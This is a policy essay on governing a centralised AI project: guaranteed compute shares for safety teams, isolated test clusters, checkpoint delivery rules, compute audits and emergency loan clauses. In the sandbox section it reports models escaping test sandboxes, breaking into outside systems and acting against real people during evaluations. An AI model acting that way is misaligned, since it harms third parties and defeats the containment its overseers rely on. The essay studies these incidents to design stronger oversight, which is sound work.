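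Testing only the final version also comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a misaligned model could do harm inside its developer's systems long before release. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside companies, and Anthropic began such an arrangement with METR in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In another article, Apollo proposes that outsiders examine whole training runs, including intermediate checkpoints, the tasks and rewards used in training, and the developer's response to warning signs. Evaluators who followed a run this way could see when a behaviour first appeared, but they would need records of the training as well as the weights.

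### Why a separate safety project might lack the newest models

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho and colleagues (2023) considered an international safety research project resembling CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. It would have large amounts of compute, its own engineers and access to models under agreements with leading developers. They worried most about this access. Researchers who worked with an advanced model might illegally copy its weights, imitate it by training another model on its answers, or learn enough about its design to build their own. Developers would be reluctant to share such valuable property, and sharing it could also spread dangerous technology.

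They suggest limiting membership, keeping information in separate compartments and giving researchers only the access their work requires. Evaluators could develop tests by sending requests to a model that stays with its developer. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need the weights, but perhaps not the latest ones. Using older weights is reasonable for developing methods but less so for deciding whether to release a model, since newer models can behave quite differently from earlier ones.

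A centralised project would own its models, so commercial rivalry wouldn't keep them from its safety teams. Secrecy still might, especially if the safety cluster were at another site or in another member country. Ho and colleagues also feared that a separate project would draw safety researchers away from the labs that build the models. They suggested that some people hold posts at both. This arrangement would also suit a single project with a distant safety cluster.

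### Machines cut off from other systems

To test a model's hacking skills, evaluators sometimes have to let it try to hack simulated targets in a closed environment called a sandbox. In 2026, several models acted outside their sandboxes. During safety testing, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. UK AISI found that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. One of Anthropic's testing partners saw Mythos 5.1 use a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it, an incident Anthropic rated low in severity.

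These incidents strengthen the case for running dangerous tests on separate machines. In a common pool, jobs from different teams usually share a network, storage and a scheduler. A model that escaped its sandbox there might reach the training run, the stored weights of other models or the logs that evaluators rely on. On a cluster with no connection to the rest of the project or to the internet, it could reach only the test machines.

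OpenAI responded with stricter isolation, encrypted checkpoints and monitoring of every job in which Astra used software tools, and it paused jobs that didn't comply. A project could also rely on software barriers within one pool of compute, which would be cheaper, but such barriers had already failed at several organisations despite their staff's efforts. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that tighter sandboxes help but that it is hard to confine something much smarter than the people who built them. Physical separation leaves a model fewer ways out, though evaluators still need a way to bring out results.

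Only some safety work needs isolated hardware. Monitoring and alignment experiments on small models don't, and monitors have to be connected to the systems they watch. Suppose a project with 100,000 accelerators isolates 3,000 for dangerous tests and keeps them busy 40 percent of the time. The unused time is equivalent to 1,800 idle accelerators, or 1.8 percent of the project's compute. The project couldn't easily lend that time to other teams, because their jobs and results would have to cross the isolation barrier. Outside scientists can't use spare time on classified weapons computers for much the same reason.

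Isolation requires separate machines, but it doesn't determine who should control them. The project's central operators could run an isolated cluster as well as the evaluators could if they were equally careful. After the incidents, Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations, and eWeek reports that it also withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI's pre-release testing. Developers who supply the test environment can thus stop tests for safety reasons that outsiders can't easily assess. Project leaders would have less reason to do this if evaluators had their own secure cluster.

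### Each copy is another target

A thief who obtains a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Keeping a second copy on a separate safety cluster gives thieves another building, another set of administrators and another network to attack. To illustrate with invented figures, if each site has an independent 1 percent chance of a theft in a year, the chance of a theft from at least one is 1.99 percent. If the safety cluster is worse protected and has a 5 percent chance, the total is 5.95 percent, and most of the risk comes from that cluster. A small team that has to guard its own data centre could well be the easier target.

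The safety teams can have current weights without a second site. If they have a guaranteed share of common compute, they only need permission to read the project's existing checkpoint store. A dedicated cluster in the same building could also read from that store, with the weights encrypted and the safety teams holding a key. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine how outside evaluators could work remotely on models that stay with their developers, and how to protect both sides' secrets. A distant safety team could also work remotely, but it would then depend on the developers' machines again.

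An isolated test cluster needs its own copy of the model's weights, at least for the length of a test. The project can move the weights in through a one-way connection, keep them encrypted when nobody is using them and delete them when the test ends. The cluster can be small, so it will have few administrators. Because it has no outside connection, the weights are harder to steal and the project is less likely to lose control of the model.

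### A delivery rule

The right to current weights should be a separate clause in the project's charter, whoever owns the machines. It could read as follows.

| Term | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Models covered | Every model whose training, including that of any model it was built from, used more than 1 percent of the compute of the project's largest finished run |
| Delivery | Each checkpoint the project keeps, and at least one a day, within 24 hours of saving |
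| Contents | Weights, versions with and without safeguards, the software that runs them, and training records |
| Early delivery | At once, if a model beats the project's previous best on general tests |
| Exceptions | Only by written decision of the board, for at most seven days, during which nobody else may use the checkpoint |
| Release | Only the exact version that the evaluators received, with its final safeguards |

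The size threshold has to count the compute used for earlier versions. A short period of further training can change what a large model does, and if only the new compute counted, leaders could call it a small run and deliver nothing. The trigger for early delivery follows UK AISI's suggestion to test a model when it passes the previous best during training. AISI also suggested testing again after significant changes to a model already in use, such as a new tool or further training, so the rule should cover updates.

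Copying 3.2 terabytes of weights over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection takes just over four minutes, so a day is ample even with security checks. Storage is the tighter limit. A 90-day training run that saved a model of this size every hour would produce 2,160 checkpoints and fill 6.9 petabytes. Developers usually overwrite most checkpoints, and keeping one a day would need only 288 terabytes.

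Evaluators can confirm that the released weights are the ones they tested by comparing digital fingerprints, short codes that change if anyone alters a file. A fingerprint of the weights would not have helped with GPT-5.5, where the safeguards around the model were in question. Evaluators also need access to the filters, instructions and settings that users will encounter, and enough time to test them after the last change.

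OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation before staff can use a model like Astra internally, and then restricts its use for a period. A centralised project could choose not to start the evaluation period until the safety teams had received the weights and everything else on the list. Leaders who delivered a checkpoint a week late would then wait a week longer to use it themselves.

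## Measuring the safety share and enforcing it

It is easy to check whether a checkpoint reached the safety teams within a day, as a delivery rule requires. A safety share is harder to check because somebody must first decide which jobs count as safety work and which machines belong in the total.

### Anthropic's 6 percent

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that safety work had taken about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) adds that the company considers the figure conservative. The estimate excluded work that improves both safety and capability, and the compute used to run Anthropic's safety classifiers, which are models that check for misuse. Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs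 less compute than training a frontier model, so the percentage doesn't measure its whole effort on safety.

Anthropic's measure counts only research compute, not the machines that serve customers. Gan's illustrative 5 percent is a share of all compute and would be about 9 percent by Anthropic's measure. Eight days is also a short period. Suppose safety experiments use 6,000 of 100,000 research accelerators, and a training run on 20,000 of the others ends. If the company then uses those 20,000 to serve customers, safety's share rises from 6 to 7.5 percent, although the safety teams have no more accelerators than before.

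Anthropic published a second figure, 12 percent, which readers interpret differently. IT之家 takes it as safety's share of the research that AI agents carry out. EconoTimes takes it as those agents' share of all research compute, in which case it doesn't measure safety work. People also interpreted OpenAI's 20 percent in different ways.

Anthropic calls these measures prototypes and says that comparisons between companies would need common methods and independent checks. It has also discussed reserving compute for safety work, partly because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The number of chips is verifiable, but what they were used for is much more a matter of judgement.

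### Logging, sorting and publishing

The AI Futures Project wants auditors to verify such figures. In November 2026 Larsen and Dean set out how a company could produce them.

The company first logs every job in a database, recording the accelerator-hours used, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For a research job, it also records the code and data, any AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents the job started. An auditor who found an unexplained training job could follow these links back to whoever set the agent to work. The links are becoming more important as AI leads more of the research. According to IT之家, Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

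Next, the company converts all the hours into hours on one standard chip, such as Nvidia's H100, and sorts the jobs using AI classifiers and human reviewers. Larsen and Dean count a job as capability research if it advances capability at all, even if it also helps safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026) defend this kind of strictness in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They argue that companies will reframe their work to escape a limit, so it is better to count some harmless work as capability research than to miss actual capability research. However, they are willing to ignore activities that use very little compute.

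A strict definition of safety work, which excludes anything that affects capability, works less well for a guaranteed share. Early research on learning from human feedback would have counted as capability research because it made chatbots more useful. If a project promised a tenth of its compute to safety work under this definition, leaders who cared only about reaching that figure would have a reason to reject such research.

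The company then estimates how much compute was idle, including spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use. Larsen and Dean give this example of the result.

| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the output later feeds into training | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Capability research | 64% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

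Even if all the "other research" is safety research, this company could describe its safety share in at least three ways. It is 4 percent of all compute, or 5.9 percent of research compute, which is close to what Anthropic reported for itself. If the company also counts the classifiers, the share is 8 percent of all compute.

Finally, the company publishes the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor verifies it. The report would include an estimated error rate, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capability projects, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be picked. If disguised capability research made up a fifth of the non-capability compute, the chance that all 30 draws would miss it is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1 percent. If it made up a twentieth, the chance is 21 percent for one report and less than 5 percent for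 two in a row. These figures assume that a reader can recognise capability research from the company's description of it.

Larsen and Dean want companies to publish their figures in documents that carry penalties for false statements. They would begin with the safety frameworks that California's law SB 53 requires and move later to financial disclosures, where executives would be liable. They expect chief executives would then check the figures carefully. A government project has no shareholders to sue it, so its statute would have to name an official who signs the report and set a penalty for a false one.

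### How a company could cheat

Lifland describes two ways a company could evade auditors. It could mislead them about the compute they can see, or use compute they can't see. For example, it might use a model it has already released to customers to do research there, then bring the results back in.

Larsen and Dean worry most about cheating that doesn't require an outright lie. A company could do capability research on somebody else's machines, or use a vague definition to classify it as something else. Staff might also conspire without their leaders' knowledge. Larsen and Dean don't think the basic procedure could verify a slowdown if companies were determined to cheat, but they argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent.

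If the margin of error is 6 percent of all compute, it is tolerable for their purpose of limiting capability research, although a company with a limit of 15 percent could reach 21. It would be nearly useless for checking a small safety share, since "other research" is only 4 percent in their example and the true figure could be zero. If the margin is 6 percent of each figure, a guaranteed 10 percent share would be between 9.4 and 10.6 percent, which is good enough.

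### What an auditor would have to count

An auditor can check a dedicated cluster by counting the accelerators, comparing their serial numbers with the purchase records and reading the electricity meter, without having to classify any job as safety work or not. But accelerators reserved for safety may be idle, or may be running capability research for someone the safety teams were told to accommodate.

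A guaranteed share is harder to check than dedicated hardware, because the machines have no fixed location and the auditor has to trust the scheduler's records. It is still easier to enforce than the limit on capability research that Larsen and Dean consider, which requires someone to classify every job in the pool. For a safety share, an auditor only has to examine the jobs charged to the safety quota, which use at most a tenth of the compute if the share is a tenth. Checking what a dedicated cluster was doing would require classifying just as many jobs.

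In both arrangements, use is a poor measure of whether leaders kept their promise. In the earlier example, the safety teams were using 5,000 of their 10,000 accelerators before the urgent test arrived. A breakdown like Larsen and Dean's would put their share at 5 percent. The other 5,000 would count as capability research if borrowers had them, or as idle if they were in a separate cluster, even though nobody had refused the safety teams anything. The project should therefore also publish how many machines the teams were owed, how many they received when they asked, and how long they waited. Auditors would need to interview researchers too, because these figures would not show the unmet needs of a team that had given up asking.

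A promised percentage also requires a full count of the project's machines. If leaders rent 25,000 accelerators elsewhere and leave them out, the safety teams' 10,000 appear to be 10 percent of the total when they are 8 percent.

### Who could make the leaders comply

The project's director can return machines to the safety teams within minutes but is also the person most likely to want them. The board has more control over the director than over the scheduler. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, the board approves every training run at a new scale, so it could refuse the next one until the safety teams had their machines back. But it would have to know the machines were missing, and a board that meets every few months knows mainly what the director reports.

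Member governments pay for the chips, and under Forethought's draft treaty they hold parts of the encrypted weights. They could withhold their funding or their parts of the weights, but few would do so because the safety share was a few thousand accelerators short. Outside evaluators stationed in the project could notice a shortfall the same day. They couldn't order anyone to correct it, so they would need to be able to report directly to the board.

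Anthropic has begun something similar with METR. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, says that six METR staff received company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The fullest product of METR's access so far is its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics, and spoke to researchers. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR didn't request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves.

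METR had access to information that the public did not. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for Anthropic's quicker progress, so it apparently saw enough of the company's compute to judge. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said that those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

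Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR did control its own conclusions and could disclose where redactions mattered. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, but Anthropic redacted nothing. Those reviewers had read only the company's internal risk report, while the later METR team saw far more.

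Compute auditors should expect the same treatment, since Anthropic lists compute among its commercially sensitive information. But the main findings of a compute audit are the percentage of machines the safety teams were owed and the percentage they received. A project's charter could forbid redacting these figures, since neither would help a rival build a better model.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a more basic doubt about auditing. There is no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and companies don't make standard claims about it that an outsider could verify or refute. A compute share is closer to such a claim, but auditors could confirm that the safety teams received every accelerator they were owed without learning whether the research made the models safer.

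Evaluators also need to be independent of the project. Anthropic says they shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR takes no payment for its work, but *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that AI companies have given it access to models and free use of them. If METR lost its relationship with one developer, it could still evaluate the others, but a centralised project would leave no others to evaluate. Member governments should therefore appoint and pay the evaluators, and the director should have no power to cancel their security clearance.

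American companies have already made some commitments of this kind. On 29 September 2026, six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Anthropic, one of the six, says the companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

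The Free Press Journal headline *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes the Accord as "morally binding", while *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "police yourselves". The auditors could become a useful source of experience with compute records if companies let them see any. A centralised project would need an obligation its leaders couldn't drop when it became inconvenient.

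### An emergency clause

Even a binding share needs an exception. A fire might destroy half the machines, or a public health emergency might need an approved model at once. If the charter has no procedure for this, leaders will improvise one. Suppose again that the project has 100,000 accelerators and owes its safety teams 10,000. The clause could read:

1. Only the board may declare a shortage, by a two-thirds vote. The director's request must name the job that needs the machines and explain why no capability job can stop instead.
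2. The project may take up to half of the safety teams' machines, but none that are monitoring a model or testing one that awaits approval.
3. A loan lasts at most 14 days. Loans may cover at most 28 days in any year.
4. The head of safety must consent. The board may overrule a refusal only unanimously.
5. The project must repay two accelerator-hours for each one it takes, on chips at least as fast. It may not return more machines at a time than it took, so that the teams can put them to use.
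6. Until it has repaid everything, the project may not start a training run larger than any it has finished, or move any model to its next stage of use.

If the project borrows 5,000 accelerators from the safety teams for 14 days, it uses 1.68 million accelerator-hours and owes twice that, or 3.36 million. It returns them by giving the safety teams an extra 5,000 accelerators for 28 days. This is manageable for capability research, which would lose less than 6 percent of its 90,000 accelerators for four weeks.

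The sixth article would deter leaders more than the repayment would. Suppose a director borrows the machines to finish a model needed in two weeks. Training ends on day 14, but the project is in debt until day 42, so the director misses the deadline by four weeks. The leader in the earlier payoff table took the machines because meeting the deadline was worth 7, but under this article, taking them would no longer meet it. The director could still borrow for emergencies that don't depend on a new model, such as the fire.

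If a foreign attack began and the unfinished model were the best defence, the clause would keep the model out of use for weeks. To allow for this, the board could have the power to lift the freeze by unanimous vote, notifying every member government the same day. Leaders could cite this power to argue for lifting the freeze in ordinary years, but without it they would probably break the clause in the first real crisis and might not restore it afterwards.

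### A director who wants to evade it

The director could most easily evade the rules by cutting the safety share without declaring a loan. The director can call the missing machines a maintenance problem, leave broken ones unrepaired or let the network slow down. The charter should therefore treat any shortfall as a loan, whatever its cause. If the safety teams ask for machines they are owed and receive less than 95 percent of them for a full day, the debt and the freeze begin automatically. Genuine faults would sometimes trigger this too, so the board could waive the freeze when a fault affected capability jobs just as badly.

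The director might next deliver every machine but transfer forty capability researchers into the safety department, where they would continue their old work. Random samples of jobs would probably expose this if the newcomers used a fifth of the quota. But the director would choose people whose work could pass for safety research, and the argument over what counts could continue past the deadline. It would be simpler to let the head of safety decide which accounts may run jobs under the quota.

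Because loans need the head of safety's consent, a director has a reason to control who holds the post. A director who can appoint the head will choose somebody who consents to every loan, and the power to dismiss the head will have much the same effect. The board should therefore appoint and dismiss the head, and the clause should treat consent as refused while the post is vacant.

A director could also avoid the freeze by describing a large run as further training on an existing model, so the size limit has to include the compute used for earlier versions, as the delivery rule does. Rented machines and new, uninstalled chips should count toward the project's total from the day it pays for them, so that the director can't shrink the safety share by leaving them out.

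If these measures fail, the director can take the machines and hide this from the board. The embedded evaluators would see safety jobs stop, and they should report the figures to the board and the member governments every week without needing the director's approval. The director could stop the reports by barring the evaluators from the building, so the charter should start the freeze whenever a report does not arrive. This protects the safety teams only against the director, because the board and the member governments can amend the charter if they also want the machines.
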